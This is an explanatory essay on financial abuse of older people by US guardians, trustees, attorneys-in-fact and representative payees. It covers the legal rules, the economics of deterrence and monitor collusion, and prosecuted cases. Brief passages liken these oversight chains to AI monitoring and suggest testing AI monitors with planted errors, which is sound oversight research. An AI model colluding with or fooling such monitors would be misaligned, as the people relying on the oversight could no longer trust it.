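# Financial Abuse of Older People by Guardians, Trustees and Attorneys-in-Fact, and What It Implies for AI Oversight

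## Who manages an older person's money, and who checks them

A fiduciary is a person or organisation with a legal duty to manage another person's affairs for that person's benefit. Financial abuse by a fiduciary is the misuse of money the fiduciary has legal authority to manage. Older people come to depend on fiduciaries when dementia, a stroke or another illness leaves them unable to handle money. The person whose money or care the fiduciary manages is called the protected person ("ward" in older sources). In the United States, four kinds of fiduciary manage most of these affairs: the attorney-in-fact, the trustee, the guardian or conservator, and the representative payee. Most of the rules are state law, so titles and duties vary, and nobody has a reliable national count of how often abuse occurs.

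Lorna Pike, an invented example, is an 83-year-old widow and retired bus driver. She owns her house, has $240,000 in savings and receives $1,900 a month from Social Security. Over one winter she pays the same plumber three times, forgets the property tax, and finds she can no longer follow a bank statement. Her daughter lives two states away, but her nephew Dale lives nearby and offers to help. Dale could get control of her money in any of the four ways covered by *Managing someone else's money*, a set of guides from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB).

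### The four arrangements

Suppose first that Lorna signed a power of attorney some years ago. This is a private document in which one person, the principal, authorises another, the agent or attorney-in-fact, to act for her. Many states have adopted the Uniform Power of Attorney Act of 2006, a model statute that the Mississippi Secretary of State publishes with its drafters' comments. Under the Act, Lorna's signature is enough, though a notary's stamp creates a presumption that the signature is genuine. The power takes effect at once and continues if she loses capacity, unless she wrote otherwise. A general power lets Dale draw on her accounts, pay her bills and sell her house. He needs her express permission for a few acts, such as making gifts or changing who inherits an account.

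Dale must keep records, but he has to show them only if a court orders it or one of the following asks: Lorna, a guardian, conservator or other fiduciary acting for her, a government agency with power to protect her, or, after her death, whoever settles her estate. The West Virginia Legislature enacted this rule in nearly the same words. Lorna's daughter is not on the list, which the drafters kept short to protect the principal's financial privacy. She can ask a court to review Dale's conduct, as can other descendants, likely heirs, caregivers and anyone else with a sufficient interest in Lorna's welfare, but she has to suspect something without having seen any account statements. The drafters concede in their comments that once the principal has lost capacity, a court petition may often be "the only means to detect and stop agent abuse."

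Banks add little oversight. A bank that accepts a notarised power of attorney in good faith has no duty to investigate, and it is treated as knowing only what the employee handling the transaction knows. If the daughter warns one teller, another who hasn't heard the warning can still honour Dale's signature. The drafters were responding to a practical problem. In a survey of lawyers, 63 percent reported occasional trouble getting others to accept powers of attorney, and another 17 percent reported frequent trouble.

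Keilitz, Hannaford-Agor and Hann, in *Addressing Power of Attorney Abuse*, interviewed 16 experts for the National Center for State Courts, a research body that serves state judges. The experts agreed that reforms should keep the power of attorney cheap, private and out of court, since the usual alternative is guardianship, which is more expensive and intrusive. Some of them had helped to draft the Act, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, the light supervision is a deliberate trade for low cost, privacy and staying out of court, which many older people want.

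In a trust, Lorna, as settlor, transfers her house and savings to a trustee, who holds legal title for the beneficiaries. In a typical living trust she is the main beneficiary, serves as her own trustee while she can, and names a successor, Dale. Under the Kansas Judicial Council's annotated text of the Uniform Trust Code, another model statute, the trustee of a trust that Lorna can revoke answers only to her while she has capacity. Once she loses capacity, the beneficiaries gain the right to information, and Dale must report at least yearly on the trust's property, income and spending and on his own pay. Where feasible, he must also ensure that an outside institution's records show that the assets belong to the trust, because the drafters thought a trustee's own books too easy to falsify or muddle.

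No court receives the yearly report unless a judge has ordered supervision. The report goes to Lorna, as the person currently eligible for payments, and to other beneficiaries who ask. As settlor, she may have weakened this check years earlier by instructing the trustee not to tell the other beneficiaries that the trust exists. Utah's current statute, the Utah Legislature's *Duty to inform and report* (2025), also lets the terms of the trust override its requirements. When Lorna loses capacity, her right to sue the trustee passes to her agent or conservator, so if Dale is both trustee and agent, he holds the right to sue himself.

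A settlor, co-trustee or beneficiary can ask a court to remove a trustee, and a judge can also do so without a request. The Utah Legislature's *Removal of trustee* (2025) follows the same pattern. The Kansas text requires a serious breach, persistent failure or unfitness, so one small breach is not enough, though several together can be. Refusing to report can also be a serious breach.

If Lorna signed nothing, or if Dale has already abused the authority she granted, someone can ask a court to appoint a manager. According to *Guardianship and Elder Mistreatment*, from the National Center on Elder Abuse, a "guardian" frequently makes personal and health decisions and a "conservator" financial ones, but usage differs, and in California a conservator may control personal care too. In Minnesota a conservator can typically sign contracts, pay bills and invest, according to the Minnesota Judicial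 Branch's *Conservatorship*. A principal keeps her own rights when an agent acts for her, but a conservator largely replaces her. Representative Claude Pepper told a congressional hearing in 1987 that "the typical ward has fewer rights than the typical convicted felon", as quoted by NYLAG (2019), a New York legal aid organisation.

A judge is supposed to supervise the conservator, mainly through the accounting, which is the conservator's own periodic report of income, spending and assets. A review consists of reading the accounting, while an audit checks it against bank statements and receipts. Under Washington State law, a conservator's report must include an accounting and, where feasible, recent bank statements. The conservator must also disclose any business relation with a person paid out of the estate, and anything of more than trivial value that the conservator or a close relative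 received from someone who sells goods or services to the protected person. The judge reviews the fees, can send a visitor to interview the protected person, and can hold a hearing on removing the conservator.

The same statute has weaknesses. A judge may extend the interval between reports to two or three years, and any duty to set up a monitoring programme depends on legislative funding. Once a judge approves a report, the law presumes it accurate on any matter it adequately disclosed. Approval after notice and a hearing also settles the conservator's liability on those matters to everyone who received notice, so a judge who approves a report without reading it makes a later challenge harder.

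Courts commonly require yearly reports from guardians. The Utah State Courts do, as did most of the courts in the National Center for State Courts' *Guardianship Monitoring Survey Report*, which drew more than 500 responses from 46 states and Washington, D.C. Respondents differed widely on what happens when a report is late or missing. Most of the responses came from a handful of states, so the survey is good evidence that practice varies but can't reliably show what is typical.

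Dale still cannot collect Lorna's Social Security. A power of attorney or a guardianship does not automatically carry that authority, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Social Security Administration Representative Payees* (2025). He must apply to the Social Security Administration to become her representative payee. Officials first decide whether she needs one, then interview him, in person where practical, and check his criminal record and any past misuse of benefits. His power covers only the monthly benefit. He must spend it on her needs and save the rest, but he is not required to have any training. In the 2024 fiscal year, about 5.7 million payees handled $81.4 billion for 7.7 million people, just over half of whom were children.

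Representative payees report to the Social Security Administration each year on how they use the benefits, except for spouses, custodial parents and certain others. If a payee does not report, the regulation *How does your representative payee account for the use of benefits?* lets the agency require the payee to collect the money in person at a local office. The agency's staff instructions also list appointing a new payee or paying the beneficiary directly as possible responses. State protection and advocacy organisations review certain payees on site, generally every three to four years, and may interview the beneficiary, visit the home and examine the financial records.

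| Arrangement | Who appoints | What passes | Who sees reports | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of attorney | The older person | Whatever the document grants, often nearly all property | Nobody, unless a court orders it or a listed person asks | The older person while capable; then a court |
| Trust | The older person | Legal title to property in the trust | Beneficiaries, usually yearly, unless the terms say otherwise | The older person while capable, if the trust is revocable; a court |
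| Guardian or conservator | A court | Control of property, personal decisions, or both | The court, usually yearly | The court |
| Representative payee | Social Security Administration | Benefit payments only | The agency, yearly, with exemptions for some relatives | The agency |

### Why the usual checks fail

People who hire someone to manage their money need no regulator for most purposes, because they can read the statements, complain, and take their business elsewhere. Lorna can do little of this. Washington's rules entitle her to a copy of her conservator's report, but she may not understand it, and if Dale collects the post she may never open it. The CFPB advises every kind of fiduciary to keep receipts and avoid paying in cash, but good records help only if a capable person looks at them.

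Legal help is also hard to get. Kohn and Koss (2016), in *Lawyers for Legal Ghosts*, report that many attorneys assume they may not represent a person under guardianship, because a court has found that the person lacks legal capacity. Kohn and Koss argue from constitutional, agency and contract law that this assumption is wrong and that such representation is essential, but lawyers who hold it will still turn these clients away. Pollock and Rusciano, in *Right to Counsel in Restoration of Rights Cases*, describe people who must petition without a lawyer to get their rights back. They have to follow court rules and gather medical evidence after a judge has declared them incapable.

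Lorna also cannot dismiss a conservator; she can only ask the judge to do it. She may also be paying everyone involved. An agent may take reasonable pay and expenses unless the power of attorney forbids it, and a conservator can ask the court to approve fees. An agent accused of abuse may use the principal's money for his own lawyer, although under the Uniform Act he must repay it if a court finds that he broke the rules. In many states, judges can also charge the estate for the lawyers who brought the case and the investigators the court appoints. A long fight over $30,000 can cost her more than that. Most representative payees, however, may not charge at all.

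### The chain, and who watches the last link

The arrangement has four roles: the protected person, the fiduciary, the monitor who checks the fiduciary, and whoever checks the monitor. In a conservatorship, the monitor is a judge with court staff. For a representative payee, it is the Social Security Administration. In a trust, it is the beneficiaries, if they ask for information and the settlor allowed them to have it. Under a power of attorney, there is usually no monitor until a relative goes to court or an agency steps in.

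Outsiders rarely see the fourth link, the oversight of judges. Appeal courts, judicial conduct commissions and state court administrators can all correct a judge in principle. But someone has to bring an appeal, and the person under guardianship, who has the strongest grievance, is the least able to do so. For *Scan of the Legal, Policy, and Practice Context and Considerations*, Teaster, Wood and colleagues (2023) interviewed and surveyed experts in state court systems. They found that in some states the central court office has no authority over the local judges who hear guardianship cases and cannot tell them what data to collect. Guardianship is also an odd fit for a court because most lawsuits end with a judgment, while in a guardianship the work starts with the appointment. Some states still code the case "closed" at that moment. Some judges have an incentive to close cases quickly because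 it makes them look efficient. In most states the same judges also hear felonies, divorces and traffic cases.

People who design oversight of AI might study this chain because theirs may be structured the same way. An AI system can act for people who cannot follow or judge what it does. Those people rely on a monitor, which may be a person, a company, a regulator or another AI system, and somebody has to check that monitor. Guardianship offers a long record of such chains working and failing, including audits, prosecutions and changes of law. The comparison is closest for the monitor, who often depends on reports written by the party being monitored and hears no complaint from the client. It is looser for the fiduciary, because a nephew who steals has a motive that everybody understands, while an AI system may do harm without one.

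### Five ways it goes wrong

The word "abuse" covers several different failures, and Lorna's case can supply one of each:

- Theft: Dale moves $20,000 from her savings into his own account.
- Self-dealing: as her conservator, Dale hires his wife's firm to replace her roof.
- Neglect: Dale lets her house insurance lapse, or a court clerk files his accounting unread.
- Capture: a judge who relies on one guardianship company to take difficult cases stops questioning its bills.
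- Corruption: a judge approves the company's bills in return for a payment.

Corruption here means any knowing abuse of the role for private gain, whether by the fiduciary or the monitor, so it includes theft by a fiduciary. Self-dealing is harder to classify, because the work may be sound and the price fair. The legal limits on it depend on the type of fiduciary. Traditionally, a trustee must act solely in the beneficiary's interest. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, an agent who acts carefully and in the principal's best interest is not liable merely because he also benefits. The drafters reasoned that most agents are relatives, who often own property jointly with the principal or expect to inherit from her.

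Neglect, capture and corruption are hardest to tell apart when the monitor is at fault. Suppose a judge approves an accounting that contains $9,000 in unexplained cash withdrawals. The judge may have had forty files to review that afternoon, may have trusted a conservator who appears in that courtroom every week, or may have taken money. The court file would look the same in all three cases. More staff might fix neglect but would do little about corruption.

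## Theory: when a fiduciary steals and when a monitor goes along

Economists usually treat theft by a trusted employee as a gamble, and the same arithmetic works for a conservator. Suppose a court has put Dale in charge of Lorna's money and he can take a sum S from her savings. If nobody stops him, he keeps it. If the court catches and punishes him, he has to return S, he loses the future income from the role (V), and he pays a fine or forfeits a bond (F). Let p be the chance that the court catches and punishes him. He then gains S with chance 1 − p and loses V + F with chance p, so stealing is a bad bet only when

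p × (S + V + F) > S.

V and F include losses other than money. F includes prison and his family refusing to speak to him, each valued at the sum the thief would pay to avoid it. A court designing penalties can rearrange the condition to V + F > S × (1 − p) / p, which shows how much the thief must stand to lose, on top of the stolen money, to be deterred.

A thief is punished only if someone audits the account, the audit detects the theft, and the court acts on the finding. The probability of punishment, p, is the product of these three chances. With invented values of 0.25 for the audit, 0.8 for detection and 0.5 for the court, p is 0.1. A $100,000 theft then has a negative expected payoff only if V + F exceeds $900,000, and few conservators have that much to lose.

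In this example, auditing everyone greatly reduces the required loss, to $150,000. This assumes that the court acts on half of its auditors' findings. The table shows what happens when it acts on one in twenty.

| Chance of an audit | Chance the audit detects the theft | Chance the court acts | p | V + F needed to deter a $100,000 theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.10 | $900,000 |
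| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | $150,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.01 | $9,900,000 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 | $2,400,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | $1,900,000 |

Since p can never exceed the chance that the court acts, the required loss in the last row is still $1.9 million even if every account is audited perfectly. Some field evidence supports this ceiling. *Corruption Lecture* (Olken, 2017) describes an experiment on Indonesian village road projects in which the chance of a government audit rose from 4 percent to 100 percent, and about 19 percent of the money still went missing. Olken suggests that a guaranteed audit may not have guaranteed punishment, since most of the auditors' findings were paperwork faults that would not support a prosecution.

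Under a power of attorney, the chance of an audit falls to the chance that a relative goes to court. If that chance is 0.05 and the other two stay at 0.8 and 0.5, p is 0.02 and the required loss is $4.9 million.

The formula also implies that a fixed penalty can deter small thefts while leaving large ones profitable. With p at 0.1 and V + F at $900,000, Dale loses $81,000 on average by stealing $10,000, but he gains $126,000 on average by stealing Lorna's entire $240,000. Large thefts are probably easier to detect, which lowers the expected gain, but a court that relies on a standard bond and the threat of a lost career should still expect the thefts that do occur to be large.

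So far p has been fixed, but in a model from Olken's lecture it falls as more people steal, because investigators can only look at so much. Let c be the share who steal, and let p equal 1 − c. With F left out, theft then pays when V is less than S × c / (1 − c). If V equals S, the tipping point is one half. When fewer than half of a county's fiduciaries steal, each one does better by staying honest, and theft dies out. When more than half steal, auditors are so busy that theft pays for everybody. A temporary crackdown that pushes the share below one half could therefore reduce theft permanently, and a temporary collapse in audit staffing could increase it permanently. Real fiduciaries differ from one another far more than the model assumes, so the sharp tipping point is an artefact, but investigators do get overloaded.

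### Pay and bonds that an offender forfeits

The idea of deterring misconduct through V and F goes back to Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*. They were thinking of corruptible police and auditors, which makes their model useful for fiduciaries and monitors alike. In Olken's version, an enforcer earns a wage w and could earn v elsewhere. Someone offers a bribe b. An enforcer who takes it and escapes detection keeps b and w; one whom the employer catches falls back to v. Honesty and corruption are equally attractive when

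w − v = b × (1 − p) / p.

This is the deterrence condition again, with the wage premium in place of V, the bribe in place of S, and no bond. If a court examiner can take a $20,000 bribe with a one in ten chance of being caught, her job must be worth $180,000 more to her than the next best one to deter her. High pay works because it gives her something to lose. Rasmusen (1992) calls this bonding model perhaps the best-known explanation for why a high wage makes workers more obedient.

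Premium pay is expensive because honest enforcers collect it too. Becker and Stigler proposed selling the job for a price equal to the premium. The buyer earns the price back over a career, so she receives only the market wage overall, but if she is fired for misconduct she loses whatever she has not yet earned back. In theory the employer could then cut audits almost to nothing and raise the price to compensate. But Olken points out that an employer who has collected large entry fees gains by firing people without cause, so some auditing has to remain.

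In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) extended the same logic and asked why firms don't follow it. In their basic model, a firm should spend nothing on monitoring, pay the market wage, and demand a bond large enough to deter theft at whatever small chance of detection remains. But American firms spent heavily on monitoring. By a fairly narrow definition, about 7 percent of private nonfarm workers were supervisors or inspectors in 1983, and businesses were spending around $12 billion a year on security.

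Dickens and colleagues considered why firms rarely require workers to post bonds. Workers often lack the cash, but that cannot fully explain it, because most have some savings and firms rarely take even those as a bond. Another possible reason is that a firm might seize a bond unfairly. Sending forfeited bonds to a charity only partly solves this, since the firm can still threaten to forfeit the bond unless the worker accepts worse conditions. They found two explanations most plausible: the law restricts penalty clauses in contracts, and harsh punishment schemes damage morale.

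A professional guardian comes closest to the employee Becker and Stigler had in mind. Suppose she earns $60,000 a year more than she could elsewhere and has ten years left before retirement. Ignoring interest, V is $600,000, so F would have to be $300,000 to reach the $900,000 in the example. Dale has no such career, and losing the conservatorship would only end a modest fee and relieve him of some errands. The court has little control over whatever keeps him honest, such as affection, reputation or an expected inheritance.

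A surety bond deters Dale less than its face value suggests. Typically, the insurer repays the estate and then tries to collect from the conservator. Lorna gets her money back, which is a good reason to require a bond, but Dale loses only what the insurer can recover from him.

Debt also weakens deterrence. Someone facing foreclosure next month gives little weight to income three years away, so V shrinks. If he has spent the money before anyone catches him and cannot return S, the condition for deterrence becomes p × (V + F) > S, and the required loss in the example rises from $900,000 to $1 million. More seriously, a person with nothing left can't pay F either, so prison is the only remaining threat.

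The formula multiplies V by p, so higher pay has no effect where detection is impossible. A study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky, described in Olken's lecture, compared the prices that purchasing officers paid for identical supplies during a 1996 corruption crackdown in Buenos Aires hospitals. In the first phase, when monitoring was intensive, prices fell by about 15 percent regardless of what the officers earned. When monitoring slackened in the next phase, hospitals with better-paid officers got lower prices. That fits the formula reasonably well, since pay should matter most when detection is possible but far from certain. The study covers only 544 purchases in one city, and the officers were salaried staff with careers to protect.

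### A monitor with something to sell

All of this assumes that an auditor who finds a theft reports it. In the earlier example of a $100,000 theft with V + F at $900,000, stealing and honesty are equally good bets. If a court examiner finds the theft and reports it, there is an even chance that the court acts and Dale loses $1 million in all. The report therefore costs him $500,000 on average, and he should be willing to pay her up to that amount for silence. If they settle on $250,000, his expected cost of stealing is the 0.2 chance that she finds the theft times $250,000, or $50,000. That leaves him an expected gain of $50,000 from the theft. Dale may not have $250,000 in cash, but he could pay over time or with favours.

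Most work on this problem starts from the economist Jean Tirole's 1986 model of hierarchy, in which a principal employs an agent and a supervisor. The agent knows how hard the job is and the principal does not, so an agent with an easy job can collect pay meant for a hard one. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of how hard the job is and sometimes finds nothing. She can hide proof but cannot forge it, so she can lie only by saying she found nothing. She and the agent can make a secret deal and rely on each other to keep it.

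Suppose that a difficult conservatorship estate takes $40,000 worth of work a year and a simple one takes $25,000. The judge can't tell them apart and allows a fee of $40,000 for either, so a conservator with a simple estate keeps an extra $15,000. If an examiner proves that the estate is simple, the judge cuts the fee to $25,000. The conservator will therefore pay the examiner up to $15,000 to keep the proof out of the file. An examiner on a flat salary earns nothing extra for reporting it, and so gains by accepting the payment.

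The examiner does at least as well by reporting honestly when her reward for proof is no smaller than the value to her of the best bribe the conservator can offer. In this example, if the bribe keeps its full value, the reward must be $15,000, which uses up the whole fee cut and saves the estate nothing. A bribe is usually worth less to the taker than it costs the giver, because she has to hide it and worry about it. If each dollar of the bribe is worth only 60 cents to her, a reward of $9,000 is enough and the estate keeps $6,000. The court might recover more by lowering her salary to reflect the chance of rewards, but only if she can tolerate an uncertain income.

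Tirole's main result is that the principal loses nothing by considering only contracts that make collusion unprofitable, and that these contracts differ from the ones a principal would write for an honest supervisor. Besides rewarding the supervisor, the principal reduces what the agent gains from concealment. The judge could cap the fee for unproven estates at $32,000, which would cut the conservator's gain from hiding proof to $7,000 and reduce the necessary reward. But conservators of difficult estates would then lose $8,000 a year, and they would either refuse the work or do less of it. Guardians for difficult people with little money are already hard to find.

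*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who accepts a bribe in advance not to look. This is harder to prove than suppressing evidence, because she has only signed an accounting she did not read. The paper shows that the principal can ignore this kind of deal when supervision is likely to produce information with little effort. That result gives no assurance where reading a file takes days and usually turns up nothing.

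### A second auditor

Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, study the same problem in a company. Shareholders rely on an auditor's reports about a manager who knows more than they do. Because the audit is imperfect, the auditor and the manager can collude. In their model, auditors are useful only when they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose.

Their more surprising result is that maximum deterrence is not the best policy when the auditor can be bribed, even if punishments have no upper limit, audits cost nothing and nobody minds risk. In the basic deterrence formula, a larger punishment, F, is always better. But punishing the manager more also raises the bribe he can offer, and so raises the cost of keeping the auditor honest.

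Kofman and Lawarree also distinguish an internal auditor, who costs nothing but may collude, from an external auditor, who costs money but never colludes. A court examiner who works with the same conservators every month resembles the internal auditor, while a state audit team from another city is closer to the external one. The court can have outsiders recheck a sample of the files its own examiner has cleared, and can calculate the sample size with simple arithmetic.

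Let D be what Dale expects to lose from an honest report, and let M be what the examiner loses if outsiders expose her. Suppose Dale pays her only if the cover-up holds. If outsiders recheck a file she has marked clean with chance q, and always find the theft when they do, the best deal he can offer is worth (1 − q) × D − q × M to her. She gains nothing by accepting once q reaches D / (D + M). If D and M are both $500,000, the court must send half of its clean files to outsiders. If the legislature then raises V + F from $900,000 to $1.9 million, D doubles to $1 million and the necessary share rises to two thirds. The tougher penalty still makes theft less attractive when the examiner is honest, but the court must have more files rechecked to keep her honest.

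The external auditor's honesty is an assumption of the model, and in practice someone has to ensure it. Outsiders who audit the same county every year will get to know people there. Rotating them may help, though they would then know less about each county.

Preventing every bribe may also cost more than it saves. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, assume that some auditors are honest by nature and that the principal can't tell which, so a reward for refusing bribes goes to all of them. In the fee example, if 19 examiners in 20 would report anyway, paying $9,000 for each of 20 findings costs $180,000 and changes the behaviour of one examiner, whose silence would have cost an estate $15,000. Tolerating the bribe is cheaper, but it weakens deterrence, and the court's saving would come at Lorna's expense.

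### Planting violations so that finding them can pay

In Tirole's model, the supervisor cannot invent evidence and gets her information without much effort. An examiner of bank statements, however, has to do tedious reading, and only she knows whether she did it. A bonus for each problem she reports rewards her for reporting problems that don't exist, while a bonus for each clean file rewards her for clearing everything. A flat salary gives her no reason to lie, but it also gives her no reason to read the statements.

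*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) illustrates a solution with a restaurant. Ann hires Bob to count the till each night and report any mismatch with the bills. Sometimes she secretly takes money from the till herself. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports none. Bob doesn't know which kind of night it is, so he can be sure of his wage only by counting the money.

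The payments depend on how often the examiner is tested. Suppose it costs her $200 worth of effort to check an accounting properly, and a state office secretly plants a false entry in one file in ten. The office pays her $200 / 0.9, about $222, for clearing an untouched file, and $200 / 0.1, or $2,000, for flagging a planted one. If she reads every file, she earns an average of 0.9 × $222 + 0.1 × $2,000 = $400 per file, or $200 after subtracting her effort. She also averages $200 if she clears every file unread or flags every file unread, so reading and guessing are equally good at these rates. If both payments rise by a tenth, reading nets $240 and guessing $220.

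Rahman proves a much more general result. Payments can sustain behaviour arbitrarily close to a desired pattern, whatever the people involved want, if and only if each departure from that pattern would be revealed by some action, perhaps a rare one. The monitor's own shortcuts need not all be detectable. Suppose the examiner skips the receipts and reads only the bank statements. If the state office can plant an error that would show up only in the receipts, it can catch her. If no conceivable test could distinguish her shortcut from a full reading, her reports carry the same information as a full reading and the court has lost nothing. Rahman's result therefore doesn't require an endless chain of monitors watching monitors.

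This solution depends on knowing every way things can go wrong. In the model, a test exists for every kind of misconduct that matters, but a state office can plant only the thefts it has thought of, and an examiner trained on those may miss a new one.

A smaller problem is that, under the letter of the contract, an examiner earns nothing for flagging a real theft, because the office did not plant it. Rahman's model avoids this because a properly paid worker misbehaves only when the principal secretly asks him to. A court would have to investigate every flag and pay examiners for confirmed real thefts as well as planted ones.

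The less often the court plants errors, the more it must pay for finding one. If it plants an error in one file in a hundred, the reward must be $20,000, and at one in a thousand, $200,000. If the court cannot pay more than $5,000 for a finding, it has to plant errors in at least 4 percent of files. Planting also takes work, because someone has to build a convincing false entry and make sure that it harms no actual estate. The US Transportation Security Administration does something similar with false images of bombs on airport X-ray screens, and developers could test AI monitors with planted errors too.

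Rahman acknowledges that the scheme's weak point is collusion. If Dale knows that his file contains a planted error, he can tell the examiner, and neither has to do any work. Adjusting the payments can remove his reason to volunteer the information, but in the two-person case no payments can stop her from buying it. Rahman reports that adding another worker makes a collusion-proof scheme possible. A court could more simply keep the conservator ignorant too, by having the state office insert the error into the examiner's copy without telling anyone in the county. Everyone would then have to trust the state office.

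Rahman also rejects a 1972 proposal by the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz that the monitor should own whatever is left after everyone else is paid, so that slacking costs him money. He argues that such a monitor has a reason to deny that work was done, because he has to pay for it. An heir who reviews a conservator's accounting is in a similar position. He has good reason to catch theft, but he also gains from each dollar not spent on the older person's care. His complaints about the cost of a home aide therefore deserve more skepticism than his complaints about missing cash.

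### Friendship, workload and the small pool

In these models, a monitor goes along because someone pays her to or because checking is tiresome. She can also go along for other reasons, some of which fit the formulas better than others.

Fear explains fairly well why a monitor goes along. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models an agent who can retaliate against the monitor. If the principal acts on every report and never otherwise, the agent can infer from any investigation that the monitor talked. A home aide who was the only person to see Dale at the cash machine will realize this. The paper's solution is for the principal to respond less predictably. If a court opens two random investigations for each one that follows a complaint, Dale can infer only a one-in-three chance that the aide complained.

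A monitor may protect a fiduciary out of friendship, without any secret payment. Suppose an examiner has worked with a conservator for years and feels each dollar he loses as a loss of 30 cents to herself. If an honest report would cost him $500,000, it feels to her like losing $150,000, and her reward for reporting has to cover that even if he offers no bribe. Tirole's condition can include this loss, but the 30 cents is unobservable, and the friendship grows with every file they handle together. External auditors help here mainly because they don't know the conservator.

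The effort cost means something different when the examiner is overworked. The $200 in the planted-file example represents the tedium of checking, which better pay can overcome. But if she has forty accountings to check and time for ten, no payment to her can supply the missing hours, and the chance that an audit detects a theft falls even if she is honest. Planted files would show that she is missing things, but not whether to discipline her or hire three more people.

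Dependence on a small pool of appointees is the hardest problem to fix within these models, because most of them assume that the principal will carry out the punishment, and this dependence can deter the judge from doing so. For example, a county might have only two agencies that accept clients who cannot pay, one of which looks after eighty people. Suppose an auditor finds that $20,000 is missing from that agency. If the judge removes it, eighty people need a new guardian by the end of the month, and the other agency has no room. The judge may reasonably order repayment and leave the agency in place. The agency then learns that V is zero, since it will not lose the work, and the court becomes even less likely to act on the next finding. Nobody has offered a bribe, and a larger bond or a better-paid examiner would change little. A third agency with spare capacity, or a public guardian who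 can take eighty people at short notice, would let the judge carry out a threat of removal.

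## Case reports: how fiduciaries take the money

The formulas let Dale take a sum from Lorna's savings without specifying how. A real thief has to get the money out of an account and then write something believable in the accounting. Court cases describe in the most detail how fiduciaries do both, although the thefts that reach a court are an unrepresentative sample of all thefts.

### Twenty closed cases

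The Government Accountability Office (GAO) carries out investigations for the US Congress. GAO's *Guardianships* (2010) examines 20 cases of abuse by guardians, a term that here includes conservators. Investigators looked for cases that had ended in a criminal conviction or a finding of civil or administrative liability within the previous 15 years. They favoured cases involving professional guardians, agencies with many clients, or relatives who had taken a great deal. They also considered location, the number of victims and whether federal money was involved. The 20 cases came from 15 states and Washington, D.C.

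Guardians in these cases stole or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. That averages about $34,000 each, but few victims lost close to that amount. A Colorado accountant took about $2 million from one woman with Alzheimer's disease, more than a third of the total. Managers at an Alaska agency took about $454,000 from at least 78 clients, or less than $6,000 each on average. GAO describes late accountings and unreported deaths at a Washington State agency, but no theft. Seven of the 20 guardians were lawyers and four were sons or nieces of the victim. In two cases somebody else took the money while the guardian failed to check, a secretary in one and the guardian's own lawyer in the other.

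GAO identified three recurring failures, and some cases involved more than one.

In 6 of the 20 cases, the court did not properly screen the guardian. An Arizona judge appointed a niece who had filed for bankruptcy twice in the previous five years and had pleaded guilty to writing bad checks. The court later let her sell her aunt's ranch provided she obtained a bond. No insurer would give her one, the sale went ahead anyway, and she took more than $150,000. (GAO also put invented applicants through four states' certification schemes, and all of them passed.)

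In 12 cases, the court did not oversee the guardian after the appointment. An Oklahoma lawyer filed no annual accounting in ten years as conservator and told relatives he had paid himself whatever he felt he deserved. The Colorado accountant went three years without reporting his fees. When the family complained, court examiners replied they had neither the time nor the knowledge to deal with the case.

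In 11 cases, courts and federal agencies did not tell each other about an abusive guardian. The Department of Veterans Affairs stopped sending one veteran's benefits to a North Carolina lawyer who had failed to file accountings two years in a row. It resumed the payments once he filed them, and it did not tell the local court. The lawyer took $332,730 over 14 years.

The penalties in these cases varied widely. A judge sentenced the Colorado accountant to 12 years in prison and ordered him to repay over $2.5 million, of which he had paid $4,366 by June 2010. Prosecutors charged nobody at the Alaska agency. A Washington State guardian who ran up $20,000 in legal fees by filing motions against a client's written wishes received a disciplinary letter and still had 86 clients. She was therefore never at much risk of losing her future income, the loss that is supposed to deter theft (V in the deterrence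 formula).

### A professional, a relative, a lawyer and a charity

GAO's cases all involve guardians and conservators, and they are old. Four recent or better-documented prosecutions cover a wider range of fiduciaries.

Gregory Oveross was a licensed professional fiduciary in the Los Angeles area. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in *Attorney General Bonta Announces the Arrest of Los Angeles Area Licensed Fiduciary* (2026) that he and his accountant stole over $6 million from five clients between 2018 and 2025. Both have pleaded not guilty and are free on bond awaiting trial, according to *The state says he stole millions from California seniors*, by the nonprofit news organisation CalMatters. CalMatters also examined the court records, which show how the alleged thefts got past a judge.

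In August 2018 a court appointed Oveross conservator for Jean Elbert, who had dementia. Prosecutors say that over about a year he wrote himself 19 checks on her accounts, totalling $670,000, and left them all out of his accounting. California's accounting form has a column for check numbers, which is meant to prevent such omissions. Checks are numbered in sequence, so if a conservator lists 201, 202 and 206, a reader can ask about the three in between. Oveross left the column blank, so there was no gap to notice, and the judge approved the accounting. A probate judge in another county told CalMatters that missing check numbers would be "a big red flag."

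Bank statements might not have exposed him either, because prosecutors allege that he altered them too. To avoid relying on the fiduciary, a court would need copies sent directly by the bank.

Elbert died in 2019. Oveross reported that he had $1.8 million for her heirs, and the court ordered him to pay it out, but he did not send her brother's $764,000 share. The brother's son sued. According to court filings, the son's lawyer found that Oveross had taken money from Elbert's accounts and had eventually paid the brother with other clients' money. In another estate, prosecutors say, he opened a second set of accounts and spent nearly all of the $1.6 million due to the heirs on himself and his associates. The son and one of Oveross's clients complained in 2023 to the state licensing bureau, which passed the case to state investigators. Oveross kept his licence until after his arrest in 2026.

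In a smaller and simpler family case, a Washington, D.C. court in 2017 made Linda Laird and her parents co-guardians and co-conservators of an 81-year-old relative with severe cognitive impairments. Laird's mother died the next year, leaving Laird and her father in charge while the relative lived in a nursing home. In August 2026 a federal jury convicted Laird of fraud, conspiracy and financial exploitation (D.C. Office of the Inspector General, *Maryland Woman Found Guilty of Financial Exploitation of an Elderly Incapacitated Victim*, 2026). She and her father, who has since died, had moved more than $21,000 in Social Security benefits and over $100,000 from the relative's bank accounts into their own. Laird spent the money on jewellery, designer shoes and football tickets. The judge has scheduled sentencing for 17 December 2026.

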